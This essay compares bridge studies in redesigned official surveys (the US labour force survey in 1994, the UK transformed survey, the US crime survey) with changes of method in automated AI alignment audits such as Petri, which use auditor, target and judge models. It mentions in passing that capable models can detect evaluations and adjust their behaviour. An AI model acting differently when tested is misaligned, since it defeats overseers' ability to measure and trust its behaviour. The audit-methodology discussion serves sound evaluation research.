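# Bridge studies in official survey redesigns as a precedent for changing AI alignment audits

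## What a change of method does to a series of measurements

A bridge study lets readers compare figures from before and after a change in measurement method. Statistical agencies run such studies when they redesign a repeated survey, because a new questionnaire or a new way of interviewing can change the published figure even when what the survey measures has not changed. Developers of AI models now face the same problem in alignment audits, which are sets of tests for unwanted behaviour in a model, such as deception or acting beyond its instructions.

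Suppose a developer audits a model and finds unwanted behaviour in 4% of runs, where a run is one complete conversation or task in one test scenario. The developer then rewrites half the scenarios and replaces the AI model that scores the transcripts. Some months after the first audit, it audits the successor model and finds the behaviour in 6% of runs. Nobody can tell from these two results how much of the increase of 2 percentage points is due to the new model and how much to the new method.

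### The parts of an observed change

The problem has the form of an identity:

observed change = real change + break effect + sampling error

A break effect, which statisticians also call a discontinuity, is the part of a change in a published figure that is due to a change of method. *Estimation of Discontinuities from the Introduction of Tablet Based Data Collection* (Smith, van den Brakel and Horsfield, 2024) gives a typical example from the UK's survey of travellers at ports and airports, where interviewers moved from paper to tablets, which can show the questions in a visitor's own language. A pilot suggested that the tablets captured more of what people spend, so recorded spending would rise even if no visitor spent more.

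The identity follows from a simple model of what a survey produces. In the version that van den Brakel, Zhang and Tam (2017), in *Measuring discontinuities due to survey process redesigns*, use, each estimate *y* is the sum of the true value *θ*, a bias *b* that belongs to the method, and a sampling error *e*. Subtracting the old estimate from the new one gives

*y*₂ − *y*₁ = (*θ*₂ − *θ*₁) + (*b*_new − *b*_old) + (*e*₂ − *e*₁)

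As long as the agency keeps its method, the two biases are equal and cancel. An agency can therefore report changes quite accurately for years with a method that gets the level wrong, and the bias only becomes visible when the method changes. The break effect is the difference between the old and new methods' biases, so knowing its size is not enough to tell which method is closer to the truth.

Collecting more data shrinks the sampling error but not the break effect. With 1,000 independent runs per model, the 2-point rise in the example has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.1 to 3.9 points. With 10,000 runs per model, the interval narrows to about 1.4 to 2.6. The developer can then be confident that the measured rate rose, but the new scenarios may account for the entire rise. The same result could also come from a real fall of 1 point combined with a break effect of 3 points. A flat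 series can also mislead, because a redesign effect can cancel a real change in the opposite direction, as van den Brakel, Smith and Compton (2008) point out in *Quality procedures for survey transitions*.

Until 2004, interviewers from Statistics Netherlands, the Dutch statistical office, visited people at home to ask about crime. In 2005, after budget cuts, the office moved most of the interviewing to the telephone and redesigned the questionnaire, and it had no money to run the old survey alongside the new one. The estimated number of offences jumped. According to van den Brakel and colleagues, the timing was very awkward because the responsible ministry was trying to reduce crime. For later redesigns of the survey, the office has included a small parallel run, a period in which it uses both the old and the new method.

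### How a repeated official survey works

To estimate what share of the population is out of work, for example, an agency draws a random sample in which every household has a known chance of selection. Interviewers ask each household the same questions in person or by telephone, or people fill in the questionnaire themselves on paper or online. Staff then code and check the answers, weight them so that the sample resembles the population, and publish an estimate.

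A different random sample would have given a slightly different estimate, and the standard error measures how large such differences typically are. For a simple random sample of 10,000 people of whom 4% report a crime, the standard error is about 0.2 percentage points. Real surveys often have larger standard errors because they interview several people in the same household or district, who tend to resemble each other.

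Labour force surveys mostly use a rotating panel, in which each household stays in the sample for several interviews before being replaced. Dutch households answer five times at three-month intervals, and Australian households answer monthly for eight months. The overlap makes estimates of change more precise, but it brings rotation group bias, in which households at their first interview give systematically different results from households at a later one. Van den Brakel and Krieg, in *Dealing with small sample sizes, rotation group bias and discontinuities*, treat both this and the break after a redesign as measurement bias. The panel can also disguise a break. If Australia introduces a new method only for incoming groups of households, the whole sample takes eight months to switch, and what would have been a jump in the series looks like a gradual drift.

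### How an automated alignment audit works

Petri, an open-source tool, is a convenient example because its documentation is public and many groups use it. Anthropic released it in October 2025 and has used it in assessing each of its Claude models since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds AI evaluation software. The UK's AI Security Institute has also used it to test whether models are inclined to sabotage AI research.

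An audit in Petri involves three AI models. The target model is the one under test. The auditor model plays the user and the surrounding environment, and probes the target. The judge reads the transcript afterwards and scores it (in other audits a person may do this). Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* follows one scenario through the whole process, and the steps are these:

1. The auditor model receives a scenario, usually a short paragraph. In the example it must play a user at the start of a manic episode who does not realise it, and see whether the target will support irrational plans.
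2. The auditor writes the target's system message (the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation), sets up any tools the scenario needs, and sends a first message. Here the user has been awake for two days and wants to empty a savings account and drive to Nevada. The tools are imitations: the auditor makes up whatever they return.
3. The target replies, the auditor responds, and so on until the auditor stops or the conversation reaches a limit, by default 30 turns.
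4. If the target resists, the auditor can roll the conversation back to an earlier point and try something softer, such as a spontaneous road trip with no mention of savings. The target keeps no memory of the abandoned branch.
5. The judge receives the complete transcript, abandoned branches included, and gives a score from 1 to 10 on each of a list of dimensions, with a written justification. An illustrative result for this scenario is 6 for unprompted sycophancy, 4 for concerning behaviour and 1 for awareness of being in a test.

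The current release comes with more than 170 scenarios and 38 dimensions, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*. A percentage like the 4% above also requires choosing a cutoff on the 1–10 scale, above which a run counts as unwanted behaviour. Lowering the cutoff from 6 to 5 can only raise the rate or leave it unchanged, whatever the model does.

In this scheme a scenario corresponds roughly to a sampled household, and the auditor model to the interviewer. But an interviewer reads out a fixed questionnaire, whereas the auditor model improvises, and this matters for sampling error. *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* describes 16 scenarios that researchers ran five times each in ordinary Petri, and calls the five repeats of a scenario "closer to five different audits that share a topic". Giving the auditor a detailed plan of the environment made the repeats much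 more alike. Runs also cluster, as neighbouring households do. The Petri audit in *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) used 1,500 runs per model version, with 100 scenarios for each of 15 kinds of failure. The paper notes that error bars which treat these runs as independent are wrong, because scores within one kind of failure resemble each other. The confidence intervals given earlier for the 2-point rise are too narrow for the same reason.

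The larger difference is that an audit has no true value to estimate. A country has a definite number of unemployed people once someone has fixed the definition, but no comparable population of scenarios exists. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) acknowledges that absolute scores depend on how many of the scenarios could plausibly bring out the behaviour in question, a proportion it calls "largely arbitrary". The break effect does not depend on a true value, only on the average results that the old and new methods would each give over very many runs on the same target model.

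### What can change

The audit protocol is everything that determines how an auditor carries out an alignment audit. Its parts correspond fairly well to those of a survey.

| Step | Official survey | Alignment audit |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing cases | population covered, sample design, sample size | set of scenarios, number of runs per scenario |
| Collecting answers | questionnaire, interviewers, choice of home visit, telephone, paper or web | auditor model and its instructions, turn limit, rollback, realism filter, tools and software around the target |
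| Turning answers into data | coding rules, classifications, error checks | judge, dimensions, scoring rules |
| Turning data into a figure | weights, estimation formula | averaging across runs, cutoff, treatment of failed runs |

Most entries in the audit column are ordinary settings that a Petri user can change between audits. For example, the realism filter is an optional check that holds back implausible moves by the auditor model. Meridian Labs' *Running Audits* says that the choice of models matters more than any other setting, and that a weak judge can add enough noise to hide real differences between targets.

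Two research groups can therefore both report "Petri scores" from quite different instruments. *Alignment Forecasting* used GPT-5.5 as both auditor and judge and allowed 30 turns. *AuditBench* (2026), a comparison of auditing techniques on models with hidden behaviours, used Claude Haiku 4.5 as auditor and Claude Sonnet 4 as judge, allowed 15 turns, and ran each of 106 standard scenarios three times. Newer variants change more than the models and turn limits. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* puts the target inside the real software that coding agents run in, and *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) starts each audit from the record of an actual coding session.

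Some changes of method are easy to miss. According to Meridian Labs' change log for Petri, a judge's refusal to score a transcript used to crash the run, but since version 3.0.6 it leaves a blank score. If judges refuse mostly on the worst transcripts, the average will depend on how the auditor handles the blanks. A statistical agency would want to know about an equivalent change in how its staff treat unanswered questions, and would probably test its effect.

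### Four ways to estimate a break effect

Agencies have used four kinds of bridge study:

- In a separate parallel survey, the agency tries the new method on a sample of its own while the regular survey continues, as happened before the 1994 redesign of the US labour force survey.
- In a split sample, the agency divides one sample at random between the old and the new method.
- With a time-series model, analysts take the series from before and after the change and estimate the jump that its usual trend and seasonal pattern do not explain.
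- Processing the same records twice means applying the old and the new rules to answers that the agency already holds.

The options for comparing old and new results depend on which part of the method changes. According to Van den Brakel and colleagues, reprocessing the existing data is enough if the redesign affects only what happens after collection. If it affects the answers themselves, the agency ideally collects data with the old and new methods at the same time. The same distinction applies to audits. A developer who replaces only the judge can have the new judge score the stored transcripts, using the command given in Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results*. A new auditor model or a new set of scenarios produces different conversations, so rescoring the old transcripts does not help.

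A statistical office cannot go back and interview last year's population, so it has to plan its overlap before the old method ends. Audits have a large advantage here, because a developer can audit last year's model again for as long as someone keeps it running. Meridian Labs relies on this in its guidance that anyone who changes the scoring rules between audits should re-run every side of the comparison, since the change invalidates it. In the example, the developer would put the older model through the new protocol. If that model shows unwanted behaviour in 7% of runs, then (sampling error aside) the break effect is 3 points, and the successor's 6% is an improvement of 1 point.

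That arithmetic measures the break on the older model, and the result would hold for the successor only if the new protocol shifts both models' results equally. The survey model similarly assumes that a method's bias stays constant over time. For audits this assumption looks doubtful, since Anthropic found that more realistic scenarios lowered the rate of drastic unrequested actions in several models but left most behaviour in most models about the same.

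### Doing without a bridge

An agency can avoid break effects by never changing its method, but an unchanged method works less well over time. Van den Brakel and colleagues report that the Dutch travel survey kept the same design from 1985 to 1998 while its response rate fell to about 55%, and that a new design raised the rate above 70%. If the people who stopped responding travel differently from those who continued, the survey's bias was changing even while its design stayed the same.

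This problem is worse for a frozen audit, because the models being tested get better at recognising tests. Anthropic notes that many capable models can detect an evaluation and adjust their behaviour. In its own results, mentions of being tested appeared notably more often in Gemini 3 Pro's output than in Gemini 2.5 Pro's under the same protocol. These mentions make it hard to believe that the same scenarios have the same bias for each generation, although they do not prove that the model behaved differently as a result.

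The other option is to declare a new series and tell readers not to compare across the break. This is honest and takes no extra work, but it discards the history, usually just when someone wants to know whether a policy has worked. The first figure in a new unemployment series still means something by itself, but the first score in a new audit series hardly does. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) cautions that a model's overall scores are rarely useful in absolute terms and that the information comes from comparing models. A developer who started a new series with each release would have nothing to compare each score with.

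## A separate parallel survey: the US labour force redesign of 1994

The official US unemployment rate comes from the Current Population Survey (CPS), for which the Census Bureau interviews about 60,000 households a month on behalf of the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). In January 1994 the two agencies introduced a new questionnaire and moved interviewers from paper to laptops. They had first tested the new method on a separate sample for a year and a half, and from the results they expected it to raise the unemployment rate by about half a percentage point. A few more months of data showed that the new method had hardly changed the rate, and that most of the half point came from the test survey itself.

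### Why the agencies changed the questionnaire

The old questionnaire's wording dated from 1967. Polivka and Miller (1998), in *The CPS after the Redesign*, describe how interviewers adapted the opening question to each respondent. If someone looked like a homemaker, the interviewer asked whether she had spent most of last week "keeping house or something else". Interviewers replaced "keeping house" with "going to school" for young people and "working" for everyone else. The next question excluded work around the house. By the 1990s far more women had jobs and some people worked from home, so these questions could confuse or offend people.

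The common meaning of "layoff" had also changed. The official definition covers people who expect their employer to call them back, and most people once understood the word that way. By the late 1980s the majority used it for losing a job for good, so a different group of people was answering yes to the same question.

A lack of money for bridge studies had delayed earlier improvements. In 1979 a national commission recommended several changes, including a stricter definition of discouraged workers, who want a job but have stopped looking because they think they will not find one. The agencies tested some of the recommendations in the 1980s but, according to Polivka and Miller, could not adopt them because they had no funding for a large overlap sample to measure the effect on the figures. The agencies adopted the stricter definition only with the 1994 redesign.

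Work on the redesign began in 1986. By then survey researchers were using methods from cognitive psychology to study how people understand questions, and laptops had made it possible to carry a household's earlier answers into a new interview. Between 1988 and 1991 the agencies tested alternative questionnaires, including in two large telephone trials. The questionnaire they chose had too many branches to be used on paper.

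Cohany, Polivka and Rothgeb explain in *Revisions in the Current Population Survey Effective January 1994* that the agencies had no money to put the old questionnaire on laptops and could not put the new one on paper. A bridge study could therefore estimate the effect of the whole redesign, but could not separate the effect of the wording from that of the computers. A developer that replaces an audit's judge and scenarios in the same release cannot separate their effects either, unless it also runs the old scenarios with the new judge.

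### The test survey and its forecast

From July 1992 to December 1993 the Census Bureau used the new method in a separate sample of about 12,000 households a month, while the main survey continued with the old method. The separate sample represented the country as a whole but not each state, because the Bureau took its design from the national crime victimization survey, which was itself being redesigned with a split sample. As in the main survey, households answered for four months, had eight months off, and then answered for another four.

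The Bureau tried to give the test survey a staff like that of the CPS. Half of the interviewers had worked on the CPS with the old method, a quarter had worked on other Census Bureau surveys, and a quarter were new. None of them interviewed for the CPS during the test, and they had their own supervisors. Using separate staff keeps interviewers from mixing up the two methods, but it also means the two surveys differ in staff as well as method.

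In 1993 the unemployment rate in the parallel survey averaged 0.5 percentage points higher than in the CPS, and the monthly gap ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 points. The gap was wider for women than for men. The agencies also expected the redesign to raise the share of women with a job by 0.7 points and lower the share of men with a job by 0.6. These differences looked plausible because the designers had reworded many questions to catch informal and occasional activity that the old ones missed. Cohany and colleagues published the comparison in February 1994. BLS has since attached a note to the article warning that later research found some of its estimates inaccurate.

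### The swap

When the CPS changed over in January 1994, the Census Bureau switched the households in the parallel survey to the old paper questionnaire and kept interviewing them until May. It mainly wanted to find out what the unemployment rate would have been in 1994 under the old method.

If the new method really added half a point, the parallel survey's estimates should have been above the CPS's through December 1993, while it used the new method, and below them from January, when it switched to the old one. The two surveys' estimates of women's employment did cross roughly as expected, but the parallel survey's unemployment rate stayed above the CPS's with either questionnaire.

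Gary Solon, an economist at the University of Michigan, gives the averages in a comment printed with Polivka and Miller's chapter. The averages exclude the first three months of the test, when the new procedures had not yet stabilised.

| Unemployment rate, % | October 1992 to December 1993 | January to May 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| Main survey (CPS) | 6.931 (old method) | 6.681 (new method) |
| Parallel survey | 7.405 (new method) | 6.993 (old method) |
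| Parallel survey minus main survey | 0.474 | 0.312 |

Polivka and Miller concluded that there was a parallel survey effect, a difference that comes from being in the test survey, whichever method its interviewers use. The test sample might happen to differ from the main one, or the test survey's supervisors might run things differently. People may also behave differently because they know they are part of an experiment, which psychologists call a Hawthorne effect.

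### Separating the two effects

Let *m* be the effect of the new method on the unemployment rate (the break effect) and *p* the parallel survey effect. Before the swap the parallel survey had the new method and the main survey did not, so the gap between them contained both effects. After the swap the main survey had the new method, and *m* counted on the other side:

gap before = *p* + *m*

gap after = *p* − *m*

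Adding the two equations removes *m*, and subtracting them removes *p*:

*p* = (gap before + gap after) / 2

*m* = (gap before − gap after) / 2

With the averages in the table, *p* is (0.474 + 0.312)/2 = 0.393 and *m* is (0.474 − 0.312)/2 = 0.081. Real changes in unemployment cancel out because each gap compares two surveys of the same months. Without the swap, the agencies would have had only the first equation and could not have told an *m* of half a point from a *p* of half a point.

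Polivka and Miller got nearly the same answer with a more elaborate method. They had 40 observations, one for each survey in each of 20 months, and 22 unknowns: *p*, *m* and the true rate in every month. They fitted these by generalized least squares, a form of regression that allows errors to differ in size or be correlated. The monthly errors are correlated because three quarters of the households in one month's sample remain in the next month's. The estimates were 0.41 for *p* and 0.079 for *m*, with a standard error of 0.076 for *m*, so a 95% confidence interval for the method effect runs from about −0.07 to 0.23 points. The new method may have had no effect on the overall rate, and it almost certainly did not add half a point.

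Solon's version, ordinary least squares on the monthly gaps, has a standard error of only 0.044. He found very little correlation between the errors of successive monthly gaps, and wondered whether Polivka and Miller had assumed too much correlation. The disagreement does not affect the conclusion, but it would matter to anyone planning the size of such a study, as would the unequal length of the two periods. Solon's formula weights both gaps equally, although one is based on fifteen months and the other on five. If the monthly errors are independent, the five months after the swap account for three quarters of the variance of *m*, and ten months on each side would have reduced that variance by a quarter with the same number of interviews.

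The new method gave an average unemployment rate of 6.7% from January to May 1994. A reader at the time who believed the forecast would have taken this as equivalent to about 6.2% under the old method, but the better estimate is 6.6%.

### What the algebra assumes

The two equations assume that each method had the same effect in 1994 as before. Polivka and Miller's full model allows each method's effect to differ before and after January 1994, and also allows for a parallel survey effect. With the old CPS as the reference point, the model has four unknowns and only two gaps to estimate them from, so it needs a further assumption. Polivka and Miller considered three. The results of applying each one to Solon's averages are shown on the right.

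| Assumption | What it implies for the unemployment rate |
|---|---|
| There is no parallel survey effect, and the new method has the same effect in both periods | The new method adds 0.47 points, and the old method gives a rate 0.79 points higher in 1994 than it would have given earlier |
| There is no parallel survey effect, and the old method has the same effect in both periods | The new method adds 0.47 points until December 1993 and takes away 0.31 from January 1994 |
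| Each method has the same effect in both periods, and there may be a parallel survey effect | The new method adds 0.08 points, and the parallel survey adds 0.39 under either method |

All three fit the two gaps perfectly, so the averages cannot be used to choose between them. Polivka and Miller chose the last because it best matched what they knew about the fieldwork, where the agencies had done everything they could to apply each method the same way before and after the swap. The alternatives are also hard to believe, because it is difficult to think of a reason why a questionnaire would raise measured unemployment in December and lower it in January.

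Some doubt remains because only 26% of the field interviewers who used the old questionnaire on the parallel sample in 1994 had used it on the CPS, and most of the others were new hires. They may have administered it differently from the experienced CPS staff of 1993. Polivka and Miller tried to relax the assumption by replacing the separate monthly rates with a smooth trend, which in principle allows one more unknown to be estimated, but the standard errors became too large for the results to be useful.

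The assumption would have to be far off to hide a method effect of half a point. Suppose the old method gave a rate *d* points higher in the 1994 parallel survey than it would have given earlier. The second gap is then *p* + *d* − *m*, and half the difference between the gaps is *m* − *d*/2. For a true method effect of 0.5 points to come out as 0.08, *d* would have to be about 0.84 points, twice the estimated parallel survey effect. Inexperienced interviewers might have shifted the estimate of *m* by a few hundredths of a point, but they are unlikely to have hidden an effect of half a point.

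Another worry was that answering one questionnaire might affect how households later answered the other. In January 1994, 88% of households in both surveys had already answered the other questionnaire. By May the share in the parallel sample had fallen to half, and none of those households had answered the new questionnaire the month before. If earlier experience had affected the answers, the gap between the surveys should have shrunk or changed sign over those months. It did neither, so Polivka and Miller kept all the households in the analysis.

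### Evidence from outside the two surveys

In a 1994 technical report for BLS, Richard Tiller and Michael Welch estimated the effect of the redesign without using the parallel survey. They used the monthly survey of employers and claims for unemployment insurance to predict what the old CPS would have given in 1994. Polivka and Miller report that this method gave a change of about 0.08 percentage points, almost exactly their own figure.

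The match is less exact than it looks because Tiller and Welch's figure also includes the effect of a change in weights. In January 1994, BLS began to weight the sample to the 1990 census instead of the 1980 one. Polivka and Miller used the 1990 weights throughout to exclude this change from their estimate, and they calculate that the new weights alone would have raised the 1993 unemployment rate by 0.10 points. Taken at face value, these figures imply that the questionnaire and the laptops had an effect of about zero. The independent check therefore supports a small effect but not the specific value of 0.08.

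The parallel survey could also have had an effect of its own. In focus groups, some supervisors said that CPS interviewers had more households to cover than interviewers on the parallel survey, and less time to go back to those that did not respond at first. Supervisors on the parallel survey also had smaller caseloads, and more time to observe the work and fix problems. If the households that need more follow-up contain more unemployed people, better follow-up would raise the measured unemployment rate under either questionnaire. This explanation is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it by giving the two surveys the same workload.

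The pilot of a new alignment audit could easily have the same problem. If the engineers who built the new protocol run the pilot, they might restart crashed runs and look into odd transcripts, while the team that does routine audits under the old protocol just drops failed runs. The gap between the two sets of results would then contain *p* as well as *m*. With a stored model, a developer can do better than the 1994 swap, because both teams can run both protocols on it in the same week. The developer can use the four results to estimate *m* separately for each team, without assuming that the methods' effects stayed the same over time. If the two estimates differ by more than sampling error, the effect of the new protocol depends on who runs it.

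### Large changes beneath a stable total

Polivka and Miller's main aim was to produce adjustment factors. Users multiply old figures by these numbers, or add them, to make the old figures comparable with new ones. The factor for the overall unemployment rate was 1.009, so close to 1 that most users could ignore it, but many of the other adjustments were too large to ignore. The table gives a selection of the factors, with standard errors in brackets.

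| Measure | 1993 average | Multiply by |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate, everyone aged 16 and over | 6.8% | 1.009 (0.011) |
| Unemployment rate, men aged 65 and over | 3.2% | 1.69 (0.25) |
| Re-entrants, as a share of the unemployed | 24.6% | 1.308 (0.022) |
| New entrants, as a share of the unemployed | 10.0% | 0.622 (0.021) |
| Out of work for 15 weeks or more, as a share of the unemployed | 34.9% | 1.169 (0.019) |
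| Part-time workers, as a share of the employed | 17.5% | 1.098 (0.008) |
| Part-time for economic reasons, as a share of the employed | 5.3% | 0.806 (0.011) |
| Discouraged workers, as a share of people outside the labour force | 1.7% | 0.500 (0.011) |

The factor for older men raises an unemployment rate of 3.2% to 5.4%. Retired people had often complained that the old interview asked them a series of questions about work that didn't apply to them. In the new one, people aged 50 or over who say they are retired go straight to a question about whether they currently want a job. Polivka and Miller think this prompts some of them to mention that they have been looking for work. The estimate is rough, with a 95% interval for the factor of about 1.2 to 2.2, but the factors for other groups over 55 mostly raise the rate too. The adjustment for older men has little effect on the overall rate because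 so few men of that age are in the labour force.

Re-entrants are people who have worked before and are looking for a job after a time outside the labour force. New entrants are looking for their first job. Before 1994, only a full-time job of at least two weeks counted as having worked before, so someone who had spent years in part-time jobs could be classified as a new entrant. The redesign counted any previous job, which moved people from the new entrant category to the re-entrant category. The agencies also reworded the question about why people were looking for work. Shifts like these change the shares of the categories, which always add up to 100%, but not the number of unemployed people.

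The old method also did rather badly at recording how long people had been out of work. Interviewers asked everyone afresh each month, and only 15% of those unemployed two months running gave a figure exactly four weeks longer the second time. Under the new method, the laptop added four or five weeks to the earlier answer, and people could answer in months or years rather than only in weeks. These changes raised the share who had been out of work for 15 weeks or more by about a sixth.

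The parallel survey effect differed between measures. The first forecast for women's employment held up well. The agencies expected a rise of 0.7 points, and the estimate that allows for a parallel survey effect was 0.84, or about 750,000 more women with a job. For men, they expected a fall of 0.6 points, but the revised estimate was a fall of only 0.25. No single correction would have fixed all the forecasts, so Polivka and Miller had to estimate *p* and *m* separately for every series. Separate estimates would also be necessary for the 38 dimensions that a judge can score in Petri, where a stable average could hide a large rise in one kind of behaviour and a fall in another.

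### What the Bureau revised

BLS did not revise its earlier official figures to account for the redesign. Polivka and Miller offer their factors to help people who use the historical data, and their paper does not represent official BLS policy. Two years after the redesign, the Bureau reissued its estimates for January 1990 to December 1993, but only to put them on the 1990 population weights. The official series therefore still changes method in January 1994, and users have to decide how to handle the change.

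This is harmless for the overall unemployment rate, and Solon wrote that "we need not lose sleep over the discontinuity". But it can mislead people who use other series. For example, the share of employed people who work part-time jumps by about 1.7 points in January 1994 because of the new questions, and someone who did not know about the redesign could mistake this for a sudden change in the labour market.

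Polivka and Miller estimated each factor separately, so adjusted figures for subgroups do not quite add up to the adjusted total. The 1992 unemployment rate, for example, is 7.47% using the factor for the total and 7.45% using factors for its parts. The factors also measure average shifts for groups and do not show which people in a group would have answered differently. Polivka and Miller considered how a researcher might build the factors into the weights of individual survey records, but advised against using such weights for anything beyond the basic totals.

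### The UK's long overlap

The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) is making a similar change, and after almost five years of overlap it has still not switched. Interviewers for its Labour Force Survey question each household five times, once a quarter. The replacement, the Transformed Labour Force Survey, keeps the five rounds, but people fill in most of it online, and ONS phones or visits those who do not respond. In a November 2023 update, ONS said that the parallel run had begun in February 2022 and that it planned to switch in March 2024.

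At that point the new survey's quarterly data already covered about three times as many people as the old survey's. The US agencies had compared a small test survey with a main survey that was working well, but the survey that ONS wanted to replace was not. Its response rate was so low in 2023 that ONS suspended publication of the figures in October. ONS responded by enlarging the sample, returning to face-to-face interviews and paying people more to take part. Completed household interviews rose from 14,180 in the third quarter of 2023 to 17,885 in the three months to May 2024, though the response rate was still only 19.6% at the end of 2024, according to a later ONS quality report. The changes to the old survey were necessary, but they meant that the baseline for the comparison was changing during the overlap.

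The switch slipped to September 2024. Before that date, ONS consulted two academic statisticians, Ray Chambers and James Brown, who advised against going ahead in the UK Statistics Authority's *Labour Market Surveys Academic Review*. They had two quarters of results from both surveys, and these differed in their levels and in how they moved over time. Modelling differences in seasonal pattern would take at least four quarters of parallel running, and following one group of households through all its interviews would take five. ONS gave up the September date in July 2024, as MNI's *TLFS transition delayed again* (2024) reported.

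In its own update that month, ONS listed what the overlap had shown. Older people were more likely to fill in the new survey and to stay in it. Many returns were incomplete because someone gave up halfway or only one member of a household answered. The two surveys gave substantially different figures for some occupations. An interviewer can ask what a "manager" manages, but an online form records whatever the person types. The surveys also differed on how many people were out of the labour force because of long-term sickness, and changing the wording and order of the answers did not explain the difference.

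A later paper from the UK Statistics Authority traced the main problems to the length of the questionnaire, since ONS was trying to collect online nearly everything that interviewers used to ask in person. In autumn 2024, ONS invited 30,000 households to try a shorter version, which took 19 minutes instead of about 30. The test could show whether more people finished, but not whether their answers changed the employment figures. ONS explained in April 2025 that testing the effect on the figures would have needed a much larger sample, more money and more time, and would have put the fieldwork of its live surveys at risk.

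The shorter survey replaced the long one in July 2025. It goes to 90,000 households a quarter, and ONS follows up 45,000 of them for four more quarters. The switch required a new overlap, because comparisons with the long version are no longer much of a guide to the break that users will see. ONS had accepted in advance that any significant change would require another period of parallel running. It made further changes in April 2026. Users have asked for at least five quarters of stable data, which, counting from that April, would take until the end of June 2027.

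According to a July 2025 update, ONS was also inviting 3,500 households that had just finished their fifth interview for the old survey to fill in the new one. Comparing two answers from the same person removes the differences between samples that affect a comparison of separate surveys. But everyone in this study answers the old questionnaire first, so it cannot separate the effect of the new questions from the effect of being interviewed again. People who have completed five interviews are also not typical of those who receive a first invitation.

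The Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR), which checks the quality of official statistics, reported in *Progress against 2025 recommendations* that ONS had done a second round of this study in autumn 2025 and had yet to publish findings from either round. OSR's *Update report Labour Force Survey Transformation*, published in April 2026, also listed an analysis of the break between the two surveys among the outstanding recommendations.

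In July 2026 ONS and its main users assessed the new survey and concluded that it was not ready. *The road ahead for the Transformed Labour Force Survey*, by two ONS directors (McKeown and Lambert, 2026), sets out the remaining steps: a progress check in January 2027, another full assessment in July 2027, and a switch to the new survey in November 2027 if the evidence supports it. ONS will not publish research figures from the new survey until the latest changes have taken full effect.

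McKeown and Lambert also write that running the two surveys side by side affects the quality of both. Earlier in 2026, ONS had too few telephone interviewers on the old survey for a time and completed fewer interviews than it expected. This had little effect on the headline figures but noticeably affected hours worked. They blame the shortfall on a mixture of operational changes and pressures, and say it showed how complex it is to run both surveys at once. In the US, the distortion in the comparison came from the parallel survey, which seems to have had the lighter workload.

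The old survey still supplies the official figures. News Anyway's *UK unemployment rate falls to 4.6% as vacancies drop 22,000 to 690,000* (2026) reported on 17 November that the estimate for July to September came from 80,271 people. The unemployment rate was 0.3 percentage points lower than in the previous quarter, and ONS attributed part of the fall to households with unusually high unemployment having just left the sample. If the switch does take place in November 2027, the two surveys will have run in parallel for five years and nine months.

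## Splitting one sample at random: the US crime survey in 1992 and 2024

The agencies behind the US labour force survey had to separate the effect of their new questionnaire from the effect of running a separate test survey. The Bureau of Justice Statistics (BJS), part of the US Department of Justice, avoided most of this problem in its crime survey in 1992 and again in 2024 by dividing the regular sample in half and using a different method in each half. Dividing a sample at random gives both halves the same kinds of household on average. If the same staff also handle both halves, a difference larger than sampling error must come from the method. In 1992 the effect of the method varied greatly by type of crime, which a single adjustment factor for violent crime would have hidden.

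### Why the new questions were meant to raise the counts

The National Crime Victimization Survey asks people about crimes they have experienced, including those they never reported to the police. In the early 1990s, Census Bureau staff interviewed about 100,000 people in 50,000 households each year for the survey. Interviewers begin with screening questions about the past six months. If someone mentions an incident, the interviewer asks detailed questions about it, and the answers determine whether it counts as a robbery, an assault or something else. The wording of the screening questions matters a great deal because the survey doesn't count incidents that nobody mentions at that stage.

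In 1976 a National Academy of Sciences panel found the survey effective but recommended better screening questions. According to *Effects of the Redesign on Victimization Estimates* (Kindermann, Lynch and Cantor, 1997), development work had found several reasons why people left crimes out. Sometimes nothing in the interview reminded them of the incident. Sometimes they remembered it but were unsure whether it counted, for example because the attacker was a relative.

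The old screening questions were short and fairly blunt, asking whether anyone had beaten the person up, knifed them, shot at them or threatened them. The new ones gave many more prompts, including weapons such as "a baseball bat, frying pan, scissors, or stick", places where something might have happened and people who might have done it. Interviewers also asked people to mention an attack or threat even if they were not certain it was a crime. The new questions asked directly about unwanted sexual activity with a stranger, a casual acquaintance or someone the person knew well, while the old ones had not mentioned sexual violence.

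The redesign also had staff conduct a larger share of interviews by telephone using a computer that displayed each question in turn. Earlier trials had suggested that this raised the counts too, presumably because interviewers were more likely to read out every prompt. As in the labour force redesign, the comparison could not separate the effect of the wording from that of the computers.

From January 1992 to June 1993, interviewers used the old method with half the sample and the new method with the other half. The overlap let BJS keep publishing year-to-year changes based on comparable data and estimate the break effect. Without the overlap, violent crime would have appeared to rise by about half between 1991 and 1992.

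### Large effects on some crimes and none on others

The table gives the 1992 results that Kindermann and colleagues report. Rates are per 1,000 people aged 12 or over for violent crimes and per 1,000 households for property crimes. The last column shows whether the ratio differs significantly from 1 at the 90% confidence level.

| Crime | Old method | New method | New divided by old | Significant |
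|---|---|---|---|---|
| All violent crime | 32.1 | 47.8 | 1.49 | yes |
| Rape | 0.7 | 1.8 | 2.57 | yes |
| Robbery | 5.9 | 6.1 | 1.03 | no |
| Aggravated assault | 9.0 | 11.1 | 1.23 | yes |
| Simple assault | 16.5 | 28.9 | 1.75 | yes |
| Burglary | 48.9 | 58.6 | 1.20 | yes |
| Household theft | 195.5 | 248.2 | 1.27 | yes |
| Motor vehicle theft | 20.1 | 18.5 | 0.92 | no |

Simple assault is an attack or threat without a weapon that causes at most a minor injury. It accounts for 12.4 points of the 15.7-point rise in the violent crime rate, or nearly 80%. Rape has the largest ratio, but the estimate is rough because the rates are so low. Rounding alone could put the ratio between about 2.3 and 2.8, and sampling error adds further uncertainty.

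The redesign may still have affected the results for robbery and motor vehicle theft. The standard errors of the robbery ratio for men (0.13) and women (0.19) imply a standard error of about 0.1 for both sexes combined. A 95% interval for the combined ratio would then run from about 0.8 to 1.2. A similar calculation for motor vehicle theft gives about 0.8 to 1.1. The effect on robbery was almost certainly much smaller than the effect on simple assault, but the split could not have detected a change of 10%.

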